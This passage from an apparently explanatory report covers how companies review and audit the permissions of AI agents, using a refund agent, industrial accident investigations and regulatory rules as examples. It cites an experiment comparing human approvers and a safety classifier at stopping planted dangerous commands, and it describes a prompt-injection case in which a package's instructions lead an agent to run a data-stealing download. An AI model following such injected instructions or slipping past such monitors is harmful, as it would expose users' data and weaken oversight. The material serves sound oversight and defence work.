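If the company still wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $1,000 without approval, it can test the agent with the cap back at $100. The agent can recommend a decision on each larger claim while a person makes the actual decision. The person should decide before seeing the recommendation, since people asked to approve an answer tend to agree with it. This gives the company evidence of how the agent would handle large refunds without risking money on its decisions.

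If it requires 300 comparisons in each price range, with no more than three mistakes, the timetable might look like this:

| Price range | Claims a month | Months to reach 300 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to $250 | 150 | 2 |
| $250 to $500 | 100 | 3 |
| $500 to $1,000 | 50 | 6 |

The cap could rise to $250 after two months, $500 after three and $1,000 after six. Three mistakes in 300 refunds from one of these ranges would put the error rate for that range below about 2.6%. If all three ranges passed, wrong refunds above $100 would cost at most about $3,600 a month. The company would be somewhat less than 95% confident in that total, because it combines three limits and any of them could be wrong. But the total is far below the $150,000 that the 2% check could not rule out.

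An agent that is wrong 1% of the time would pass each range about two times in three. The company should set the pass mark and the number of comparisons beforehand, because collecting more cases until the result looks good makes the limit unreliable. If engineers change the agent to correct a fault, the count starts again.

After each increase, staff should check every refund in the new range for the first month, since people may behave differently once they know the agent can pay them on its own. Research on self-driving cars uses a similar approach, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* calls "confidence bootstrapping". Developers limit exposure at first, then use safe operation to support stronger predictions.

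### Authorising future changes in advance

Full reviews are poorly suited to changes that a company expects to make repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use AI software, which manufacturers retrain on new data. A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application, but a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in an application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

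In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that it reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone, and of all of them together.

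The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that slight declines can't add up unnoticed. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and leave the change out. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for going back to an earlier version.

The agency's hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan lets the manufacturer release a version retrained to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to offer that ability, because the plan included no way to test it. In another example, the maker of ventilator software carries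 out a planned change but has to use a different standard for judging correct answers, so it also needs a new application.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers couldn't identify what was holding manufacturers back. One possible reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes as a serious limit for innovative AI.

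Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for overall accuracy and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This example shows that a manufacturer can update a model this way, but not whether such plans make devices safer.

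Unlike a device manufacturer, the refund company doesn't retrain the model itself, so its plan must rely on tests and enforced limits. For the next six months, it might accept minor model updates without a review if the new version passes a set of saved claims, the payment tool still blocks a $101 refund, and the old version stays available for a month. New tools, new types of customer and higher limits would still need a review.

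The pass mark should allow for chance. Suppose again that the approved model wrongly pays six of 300 saved claims. If the pass mark allowed up to six wrong payments, the company would reject about two in five new versions that were exactly as good. If it allowed up to 11, the company would accept nearly all of those, but also nearly half the versions that were twice as bad. With 1,200 claims and a pass mark of 33, it would make either mistake at most about 3% of the time. If the company can't collect that many claims, it should use the plan only where a bad update could do little harm before the weekly tests or human checks caught it.

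### Updating the record and telling people

The last gap in CONDEA Vista's plan was an ambiguous instruction. The day supervisor phoned the process supervisor, who hadn't been at the plant that day, and suggested injecting a short burst of steam. The process supervisor agreed. The day supervisor then wrote a one-line instruction to use steam to clear the blockage and spoke briefly to his replacement. The night supervisor took this to mean continuous steam, and the reactor exploded minutes after an operator turned the steam on, though nobody died. The CSB concluded that the lack of written instructions had made the misunderstanding more likely. It added that a technical manager might have spotted the plan's flaws if the plant had required approval for it.

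A clear notice of the new refund limit would read: "From Monday, the agent may pay consumers up to $250 without approval. Staff must check every refund over $100 by the next working day. Business claims still go to the support team." "The agent can now handle bigger refunds" would be easy to misread. The company should send the clear version to the checkers, support staff and engineers before the new limit takes effect, and someone should then confirm that the live settings match the notice.

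The updated record should give the evidence for the new limits in numbers, such as "three mistakes in 300 claims between $100 and $250, using this model version." The next reviewers can compare those numbers with their own results, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "performing well."

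## Who should own the review

The refund company's head of customer support could notice that the agent might be able to handle larger refunds, run the tests, raise the cap and later report that there were no problems, all without anyone else looking at the decision. Involving more people doesn't necessarily help, because each may assume that someone else has examined the decision carefully. At Torrance, for example, five managers approved the reused variance one at a time without a meeting. A company needs to decide who is responsible for each part of a review.

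### Four roles in a review

People have to notice a change, assess its possible effects, decide what the agent may do now, and check that decision. At the refund company, an engineer might notice a new model version in the logs. The engineer and a fraud specialist would test it. The head of customer support, the accountable owner in the approval record, would decide whether to keep the $100 cap. Someone from finance would then check that the test results supported the decision.

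The same person can notice a problem and assess it. But someone else should also check the owner's decision, and people who notice a problem need a way to get an answer. In July 2001, a tank of sulphuric acid collapsed at the Motiva refinery in Delaware City, killing one worker and injuring eight. According to a summary by the CSB, the refinery's inspectors had recommended full internal inspections "as soon as possible" in three consecutive annual reports. Three weeks before the accident, an operator formally reported holes in two tanks. Motiva investigated the report but didn't correct the faults.

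The inspectors and the operator had done their part. Requiring a written answer to each warning by a set date would have made the faults harder to leave unfixed. The refund company could give its head of customer support two working days to respond to an alert, and send it to the next manager up if there is no response.

Many organisations probably haven't assigned these roles. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 39% of organisations described their use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy. An organisation without a policy is unlikely to have named anyone to decide what its agents may do.

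### Who could fill each role

| Candidate | Notices | Assesses | Decides | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Odd behaviour and new kinds of task | Can describe real cases | Only within limits set by others | No |
| Team running the agent | Most changes | Yes, with the best knowledge of the agent | Yes, if the agent can do little harm | Only a colleague's decision on a low-risk agent |
| Security or risk function | Changes in access, and patterns across agents | Fraud and security risks | Can narrow permissions, or refuse to widen them | Yes |
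| Model's vendor | Changes to the model and its default settings | Can supply test results | No | No |
| Outside auditor | Seldom in time | Can test the controls | No | Yes, for the most dangerous agents |
| Another AI system | Yes, at any hour | Can run tests and compare settings | No | Single actions only |

The team running the agent understands it best but also has the most to gain from trusting it. A short-staffed support manager benefits whenever the agent takes over more work, while the cost of wrong refunds may come out of another department's budget. Charging those losses to the support budget would give the manager a reason to weigh them against the benefit of handing over more work.

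Users are often the first to see a failure, but they too want to finish their work without interruptions. Companies can set limits that users can't change and let them choose how to work within those limits. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organisation.

The vendor is the first to know about a new model or default. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on its smaller plans, it kept the mode optional for Enterprise customers so administrators had time to review the change, and promised to notify them before ending that exception. But a vendor can't know that the refund agent's cap depends on a 10% check. It also usually earns more when customers use its agents more.

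Another AI system shouldn't decide what an agent is allowed to do, because a company can't hold it responsible for the result. It may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both run on the same model. But it can compare every tool definition overnight and block a bad command in seconds.

### How well people check single actions

In many deployments, the only person overseeing the agent is the user who approves its actions one by one. The most direct evidence on how well this works is Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. The 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of them, while the automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

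The testers caught fewer commands as their sessions went on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only slightly more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A company that adds a human check to an automated one therefore can't assume that the two will fail independently.

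The experiment covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier stops harmless ones. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because an AI model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

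Simon Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests. The download looks routine, but the program that performs it steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

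His preference amounts to setting a tighter boundary, which a person can do without reading every command. Some evidence also suggests that people give larger decisions more thought. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The gap suggests that people still read plans, but it doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in them. A user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and most single commands are harmless and deserve approval.

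Approving every refund would mean about 12,000 decisions in six months. Reviewing the agent's boundary takes only a few, and the owner has time to read the test results before making them. Owners can rubber-stamp a renewal too, but it is far easier to check how one decision was made than 12,000. A company should still require individual approval for a few actions with serious enough consequences. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

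### Cost-cutting before the BP Texas City explosion

An owner under pressure to save money or time may approve a change that someone else would stop. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a distillation tower overfilled with hydrocarbons. The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the CSB, all 15 were in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to a drum that vented flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air.

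BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. CBS News reported that BP soon afterwards ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left Texas City "vulnerable to a catastrophe".

BP's own audits and investigations had already identified many of the safety problems that led to the accident, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007). Executives also knew of safety problems at the refinery, according to a chronology published with *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, by the CSB's chairman at the time. Supervisors knew that an instrument for measuring the liquid level was faulty, yet they signed off on equipment checks that no one had done. The CSB saw this as a sign of pressure to keep production going.

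The auditors were independent of the refinery, but that didn't help much because no one had to act on their findings. Formal independence can also be weaker than it looks. The FAA had delegated parts of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. A company therefore needs to ask whom a checker works for and whether the checker can stop or reverse a decision.

When the CSB asked OSHA to add organisational changes to its rule, it listed three kinds that may affect process safety:

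- **Major reorganisations**, such as mergers and acquisitions.
- **Personnel changes**, including changes in staffing levels or experience.
- **Policy changes**, such as budget cuts.

The refund company could adopt the same list. If it merged with a competitor, replaced two experienced checkers with new recruits, or cut the budget for checking, it would reopen the agent's approval. Someone outside customer support should take part in that review, because the head of support might have a savings target.

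A single accident can't show how often budget cuts cause harm, and disaster investigators will usually find some earlier cuts. But at Texas City, the people with the authority to act already knew about many of the problems, so another report wouldn't have been enough.

### What research on change boards found

One response to conflicts of interest is to send every change to a central committee. Many software organisations have done this with a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves changes before release. Regulations often require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. *Streamlining change approval*, from the DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, says that approval by such boards or by senior managers makes software delivery slower and less stable.

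The finding comes from surveys that Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim used for their 2018 book *Accelerate*, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations over four years. They asked whether an outside body approved every change, only high-risk changes needed approval, colleagues reviewed one another's work, or there was no approval process. They compared the answers with how quickly teams delivered software and how often it failed.

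Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered from failures more slowly. According to a passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better. In DORA's 2019 survey, organisations with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. GitLab's *DORA Metrics* gives a figure of 39,000 professionals over seven years for the whole programme, but not all of them answered these questions.

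The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found something similar in its 2021 report on technology changes at financial firms. Change advisory boards had approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some had not rejected any during 2019. A board that never rejects a change is probably adding little, although the firms may have prepared those changes well.

These results don't settle the question for agents. Respondents reported both their approval process and their own performance, and a company with fragile systems may have set up a board because its changes kept failing. The failure rate also counts a brief outage the same as a disaster, so a board could prevent one very costly mistake every few years without affecting the figures. A software team can often restore the previous version, but the refund company can't easily recover money from a fraudster.

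Still, they are a good reason not to send everything to a board. If 200 agents each change once a week, a board that meets for two hours a week has 36 seconds per change. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes DORA's alternative as review by colleagues, backed by automated tests that catch bad changes early. That suits most changes to agents. A central group can set the rules, check a sample of changes and save its meetings for the few that could do serious damage.

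### How trading rules divide the work

Investment firms have faced a similar problem for years, because a faulty trading algorithm can lose a lot of money before anyone reacts. The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, specifies who must review a change.

A person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. A designated person must also review any proposed material change to the live trading environment, in proportion to the size of the change. The firm must record when it made each material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. It must also tell the traders in charge of the algorithm and the compliance and risk management functions about any change in what its systems do.

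Every year, the firm assesses its algorithms and how it governs them. The risk management function writes the report, the internal audit function examines it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. A firm that buys its software from a vendor remains fully responsible for these duties.

This is a good model for agents that can spend money. It separates the people who trade from those who assess the controls, and it creates a record of who approved what. But the regulation leaves firms to judge which changes are material, so they still need a screening test. Many agents would also need assessment more than once a year.

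### The AI Act's duties on deployers

The AI Act is less specific about who decides. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the system logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

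The word "authority" matters because a junior employee who may only pass complaints to a manager can't oversee a system effectively. But Article 26 doesn't say who inside the organisation should approve wider permissions, or require someone else to check that decision. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider under the Act, with much heavier duties, so the review's owner needs to know when a change would have that effect.

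The EU has postponed these duties, and they wouldn't bind the refund company, but the company could still adopt the requirement that overseers have the skill and authority to act.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

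1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

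The accord gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are due to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

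The four layers mostly concern checking, and none specifies who decides whether to restrict a model, though the board committee could press for an answer. The accord also applies to the developers of advanced models, so a company that rents one would still need its own reviewer, because an audit confirming that OpenAI's controls work wouldn't cover the refund company's payment tool.

It is also unclear how far the public should trust the auditors. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in *Fortune*, calls this a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors, but the question is fair because a company pays its own auditor and can choose another one next year. The company's customers should at least ask who the auditor is, what they tested and whether they can publish bad results.

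### Who may stop an agent

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that someone with the authority to do so must be able to halt a model at any moment, even partway through a task. He also wants companies to decide for themselves what a model can access, and says that a vendor's assurances don't relieve them of responsibility. No model should check its own work, and audits shouldn't depend on the model under review.

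A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a 37-page document that is meant to keep people in meaningful control and will guide model development from 2027. Microsoft sells both AI models and the software companies use to control them, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice is still sensible, but Nadella's rule leaves each company to choose who is authorised.

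Every checker and on-call engineer at the refund company should be able to stop its agent without asking. If a checker pauses it by mistake, staff have to release refunds by hand, which takes about three and a half hours of work a day. If nobody dares to pause it during a fraud, the company could lose $10,000 a day. But only the owner should be able to restart the agent or raise its limits. Zeltser similarly reserves any increase in autonomy for the accountable person.

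Trading firms must similarly give compliance staff either direct access to the control that cancels all of an algorithm's orders or direct contact at all times with someone who has it. Where stopping an agent is dangerous, as with an agent that works to contain cyberattacks, fewer people should have the power to stop it, and at least one of them should always be on call.

### Matching the owner to the possible harm

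A company can divide the work according to the worst credible harm an agent could do. The amounts below are examples, which a larger or smaller company would change:

| Severity | Worst credible harm | Who assesses | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under $1,000, and easy to reverse | A colleague of whoever proposed the change | Team leader | Risk function, on a random sample |
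| Medium | $1,000 to $50,000, or hard to reverse for a few people | The team and a specialist from outside it | Head of department | Risk function, before permissions widen |
| High | Over $50,000, a danger to life or health, or no known limit | Specialists from several departments | An executive outside the department that wants the change | Internal audit, before permissions widen, and an outside auditor once a year |

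Anyone who notices a change should be able to report it. Reviewers should judge a change by the harm the agent could do after it, since the change may give a harmless agent a dangerous tool. If the person assessing the change and the person deciding on it disagree, the decision should move up a level, as the CSB recommended after Torrance.

The same principle applies to single actions. In one of Zeltser's sample rows, an analyst can approve disconnecting a workstation from the network, but the incident response lead must approve disconnecting a server or more than five workstations.

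For the refund agent, the worst credible harm at approval was $40,000 over a weekend, so it falls into the medium group. The head of customer support decides, a fraud specialist from finance helps with the assessment, and the risk function checks the evidence before any limit rises. The changes that followed would go to different people:

| Proposed change | Worst credible harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
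| Raise the cap to $1,000 and keep the $10,000 daily total | $40,000 | Head of customer support |
| Raise the daily total to $20,000 | $80,000 | Finance director |
| Add account credit with no daily total | No known limit | Finance director |
| Cut the checks from 10% to 2% | At least $40,000, and more if a fraud continues into the week | Finance director, if it could exceed $50,000 |

The head of customer support could avoid involving the finance director by proposing a single daily limit on refunds and credit combined. That would be a good outcome because it would also make the agent safer. The higher refund cap would still need the usual tests, since it could raise ordinary monthly losses even if the worst-case weekend loss stayed the same.

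The time needed for independent checking seems manageable. If the company has 20 higher-risk agents and reviews each twice a year, an extra hour of checking per review adds 40 hours a year. A small company with no risk function could ask a manager from another department to do the checking, provided that manager doesn't benefit from the change.

One change can affect many agents at once. If all 200 agents use the same model, one person should coordinate tests of the new version and share the results, so that 200 owners don't repeat the work. Each owner would still decide whether the results apply to their agent. Zeltser also recommends giving the whole set of permissions an owner, such as the head of security, who can reopen every approval when the model changes.

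### When the owner leaves

Zeltser advises companies to record the owner's name and title but assign the responsibility to the role, so that the next person takes it on. This works when a company replaces the head of customer support, but fails if the company abolishes the job, leaves it empty for months or appoints someone who doesn't know it includes this duty.

The company should therefore treat the owner's departure as a trigger for review. The staff directory can alert the risk function when the owner resigns, changes jobs or goes on long leave. The owner's manager then takes over until a successor accepts the role in writing. Before leaving, the owner should spend an hour with the successor or the manager going through the approval record and any doubts it leaves out.

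Until somebody accepts ownership, the agent can keep its current limits but shouldn't get new tools, new customers or higher caps. If nobody has accepted after 30 days, the payment tool should lower the refund cap to $0, as it would if the approval had expired. The manager can prevent this by naming a successor or formally becoming the owner.

The new owner should read the record, confirm that the live limits match it and decide within a month whether they are willing to answer for the agent as it stands. They needn't repeat every test on the first day. If the company had followed these steps when it reorganised the team that approved the refund agent, the new owner would have had a reason to ask why the $100 cap depended on a 10% check, and someone from the old team would still have been there to explain.

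## How reviews fail and how to audit them

A company's permission reviews may catch nothing even when every agent has an owner, an expiry date and a signed form. An auditor can rarely tell this from the forms, because careless and careful reviews look much the same on file. The auditor has to check the forms against other evidence, such as the system's logs, the live settings or the original test results.

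| Failure | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The review finishes after the change is live | The approval has a later date than the change in the system's log |
| The form records a decision somebody has already made | Someone opened the form after the decision, or the work differs from what the form describes |
| The owner renews without evidence | The file has no test results, or one person approved hundreds of items in minutes |
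| Reviews and follow-up work pile up | Items stay open long past their due dates |
| Settings no longer match the record | A live value differs from the recorded one |

### Twelve years of reviews at Williams Geismar

On 13 June 2013, a heat exchanger burst at the Williams petrochemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The explosion and fire killed two employees, and 167 people reported injuries. A change made in 2001 had created the danger, and the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes how successive reviews failed to remove it.

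The plant used two heat exchangers, called reboilers, to heat a distillation column. Originally both ran all the time with no valves between them and the column, so a relief valve on top of the column protected them from excess pressure. In 2001, Williams added valves so it could clean one reboiler while the other kept running. But closing those valves also cut the idle reboiler off from the relief valve.

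Williams installed the valves during a shutdown that lasted from 4 January to 20 February 2001. Staff carried out the pre-startup safety review on 1 February. That review should have confirmed that the management of change (MOC) review was done, but staff didn't open the MOC review until 2 March, ten days after the shutdown ended. Managers approved it on 6 April, after the plant had run with the new valves for more than six weeks.

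The late review was also poor. Six departments answered a checklist with "yes", "no" or "n/a". They indicated that the valves didn't need locking open, that the existing operating procedures were adequate and that the change didn't need a full hazard analysis. The CSB faulted all three answers. Managers also approved the pre-startup form with important questions left blank, including whether anyone had completed a hazard analysis.

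A reviewer who spotted the hazard in January could have asked for a different design, but by April the same objection might have meant shutting down a working unit. The dates alone don't explain the explosion, though, because it could still have happened if the same people had given the same answers in January.

In 2006, a hazard analysis team noticed that the reboilers might not have enough pressure relief and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. Williams took about three and a half years to mark this "Complete", and even then staff had locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use. An MOC review of the lock might have exposed the mistake, but nobody did one. In 2008, an engineering contractor warned Williams that the reboilers lacked protection, but the company assumed that its plan to lock the valves open would fix this.

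In 2011, the next hazard analysis team relied on the tracking database instead of checking the equipment. The team listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as a safeguard and rated a rupture "improbable". Two years later, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the hot-water valves on the idle reboiler. Liquid propane had collected inside unnoticed and had no room to expand. The reboiler exploded about three minutes later.

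Williams then fitted a relief valve to each reboiler. It also began holding MOC reviews as group meetings, instead of passing a folder from desk to desk. The CSB recommended that the company measure whether every change that needed an MOC review got one, and how good and complete those reviews were. It asked for similar measures of pre-startup reviews, follow-up work and operating procedures. It also wanted an expert from outside the plant to assess the programmes at least every three years.

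Williams adopted 20 metrics, and the CSB closed that recommendation in June 2017. As with the Torrance recommendation, the CSB relied on the company's documents rather than on evidence that reviews had improved. Checking whether every change had a review is especially useful, because a count of completed forms would have included the late 2001 review and missed the lock that nobody reviewed.

### An approval that didn't fit the work at Valero

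At Valero's refinery in Meraux, Louisiana, managers on site used the management-of-change (MOC) process for isolating a safety device to document an approval that a senior manager had already given by phone. According to the CSB's *Incident Reports* (2025), the accident happened on 10 April 2020, after a heavy rainstorm. An emergency relief valve had stuck open and was sending flammable gas to the flare, which burns off excess gas. Two managers phoned the manager of the complex, who told them to "reseat" the valve. At Valero, this meant gradually closing an isolation valve on the inlet side until the pressure fell enough for the relief valve to shut.

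The crew had safety concerns about reaching either of the two inlet valves, so they began closing a larger valve on the outlet side. The inlet valves could withstand 2,470 pounds per square inch, but the outlet valve could withstand only 275, and closing it would expose it to about 2,100. It failed when it was about 90% closed. The gas exploded, seriously injuring an operator and causing about $5.15 million in damage.

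The CSB says the probable cause was closing the outlet valve instead of an inlet valve. It doesn't blame the paperwork, and a quick decision by phone may have been reasonable in the middle of the night. But the crew then changed the method, and nobody recognised that the new one was far more dangerous. When paperwork only records a decision, nobody has to compare the approval with the work, so a switch like this is likely to go unnoticed.

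The refund company could make the same mistake. Suppose claims pile up one Saturday, and the agent's owner agrees by phone to raise the cap to $250 until morning. The on-call engineer can't change the cap, so he uses a finance manager's password to log the agent in to an account with no cap. On Monday, someone files a form recording only that the owner approved "a temporary change to clear the backlog". An emergency approval should instead name the exact setting and value, and the engineer should have to call the owner back before doing anything the approval doesn't cover. An auditor can then compare the approval with the log.

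### What reviewers do with a long list

The best figures on careless renewal come from access reviews, in which managers periodically check what each employee can use and remove whatever that person no longer needs. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, a dissertation on identity and access management, includes a study of one such review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, about 84 each:

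| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the permission | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoke it | 887 | 1.2% |
| None made | 3,461 | 4.8% |

That is about one revocation per reviewer. The totals don't show how many reviewers approved everything on their list, or how many approvals were wrong, since most permissions are probably justified. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues asked ten specialists what share of access in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and their answers averaged 22.8%. If that were true of the European company, its reviewers would have missed about 19 in every 20 excessive permissions. But the specialists were estimating for organisations in general, so the comparison is rough.

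Kern and three colleagues wrote a program that predicts how other reviewers with relevant experience would have decided each case. On one large system, it flagged 33 approvals as suspicious, and experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. Four of the flagged approvals, all by one system administrator, were for two people who had left the company. Their manager had already marked their other permissions for removal, but the administrator didn't know they had left. The researchers set the program to flag only a small number of likely mistakes, so 30 is not an estimate of the total.

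Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 102 students each reviewed 160 permissions at an imaginary marketing department. Exactly half of the permissions should have been removed. The students kept 56%, and about a fifth of those they kept were excessive, even though they had all the information they needed and no colleagues to inconvenience. A manager at a real company has more reason to approve. She will quickly hear about it and be blamed if she removes a permission a colleague needs, whereas an excessive permission she keeps may go unnoticed, and she shares responsibility for it with everyone who approved it before her.

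One student accepted all 160 permissions and another rejected them all. The six who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 91% for the whole group. But time spent did not correlate significantly with accuracy across the whole group, and six people are too few to set a cut-off. A review that is very fast or gives every permission the same answer is worth checking, but it may be correct.

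Some software makes it easier to approve everything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Making Access Decisions*, a help page for access-review software, describes an option that marks every recommended item as approved before the reviewer signs off, though the reviewer can still change any of them. This may do little harm, since preselecting "accept" in the students' experiment saved about a quarter of their time without significantly affecting accuracy. But an approval the reviewer left in place is weaker evidence than one the reviewer chose, so an audit should count the two separately.

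The share of permissions that reviewers remove is a popular measure, but it is easy to misread. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, suggests holding reviews more often when they lead to many significant changes and less often when they lead to few. If reviewers approve nearly everything without looking, a company that follows this advice will review less often. Before cutting back, it should add a few harmless permissions that clearly should be removed and check how many the reviewers remove.

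### Permissions that nobody needs

A reviewer also has to know whether a program needs its permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) studied 789 open-source applications made of small programs that AWS runs on demand. It compared the permissions each application had with those its code needed, and found that 47.7% of them had too many. On average, an application had about 419 permissions and needed fewer than two.

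Wildcards, patterns that can grant every action on a service at once, push that average up, so a typical application is less extreme. The researchers analysed code, not logs from live systems, and the applications weren't AI agents. An agent's needs are harder to work out from code because the model chooses its actions as it runs, so an auditor should start from the agent's activity logs.

Permissions can also grow without any action by the customer. In December 2021, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount, AWS accidentally gave one of its ready-made policies permission to read stored files, though the policy was meant to show only information about them. An auditor who checked only the policy's name against the approval record would have missed the change, so auditors need to compare what the policy allows with what was approved.

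A coding agent's tools can similarly change while its configuration file stays the same, if the file doesn't fix their versions. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent set-ups in public code repositories. Among those configured to use Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, 24.5% had at least one tool package without a fixed version. The study didn't measure whether this caused harm. It also found that its scanner and the automated audit of the scanner's results had made the same mistake about a permission rule. An auditor who relies on the reviewers' software can repeat their errors, so at least some checks should use a different method, such as attempting the forbidden action.

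Agent configuration files may contain little information about permissions. According to *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), only about 0.5% of 6,145 such files declared explicit permissions. About 58% had not changed since they were first saved. Two-thirds of the files were less than six months old, and someone may have reread a file without changing it, so the lack of changes doesn't necessarily mean neglect.

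### Seven measures for an audit

The guidance for the Security Autonomy Matrix proposes five measures: overdue renewals, the time from a trigger to an enforced change, renewals without evidence, drift between the record and the settings, and incidents under a permission the company had granted. The table adds the share of changes reviewed before they went live and the share of reviews that reach the same conclusion when somebody repeats them.

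| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Changes reviewed before going live | Match every change in the system logs with a review record and compare the dates |
| Overdue renewals | Count expired approvals, and check that each agent's permissions really dropped |
| Time from trigger to enforced change | Time the reopening of the approval and the change of settings separately |
| Renewals without evidence | Count renewals with no test results or error rates on file |
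| Drift between record and setting | Test a random sample of live limits |
| Incidents under a granted permission | Ask whether the approval record anticipated the harm and whether the safeguard worked |
| Reviews that hold up | Have someone with no stake repeat a random sample from the original evidence |

The time to enforce a change needs two figures, one for the owner's decision and one for putting it into effect, because a single figure wouldn't show which step was slow. Suppose an alert reports a new model on 1 March. On 3 March, the refund agent's owner reopens the approval and cuts the cap from $1,000 to $100, but an engineer doesn't change the payment tool until 17 March. The decision took two days and enforcing it took another two weeks, during which the record showed a cap of $100 but the agent could still pay $1,000.

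A low incident count is reassuring only if the other measures are good, because a company that seldom checks its agents' work will find few incidents.

### A worked example

Suppose the refund company has 20 higher-risk agents that each change once a week, or 260 changes in a quarter. Its register holds 208 reviews, counting both quick screenings and full reviews. Every form is complete, so the managers report 100%.

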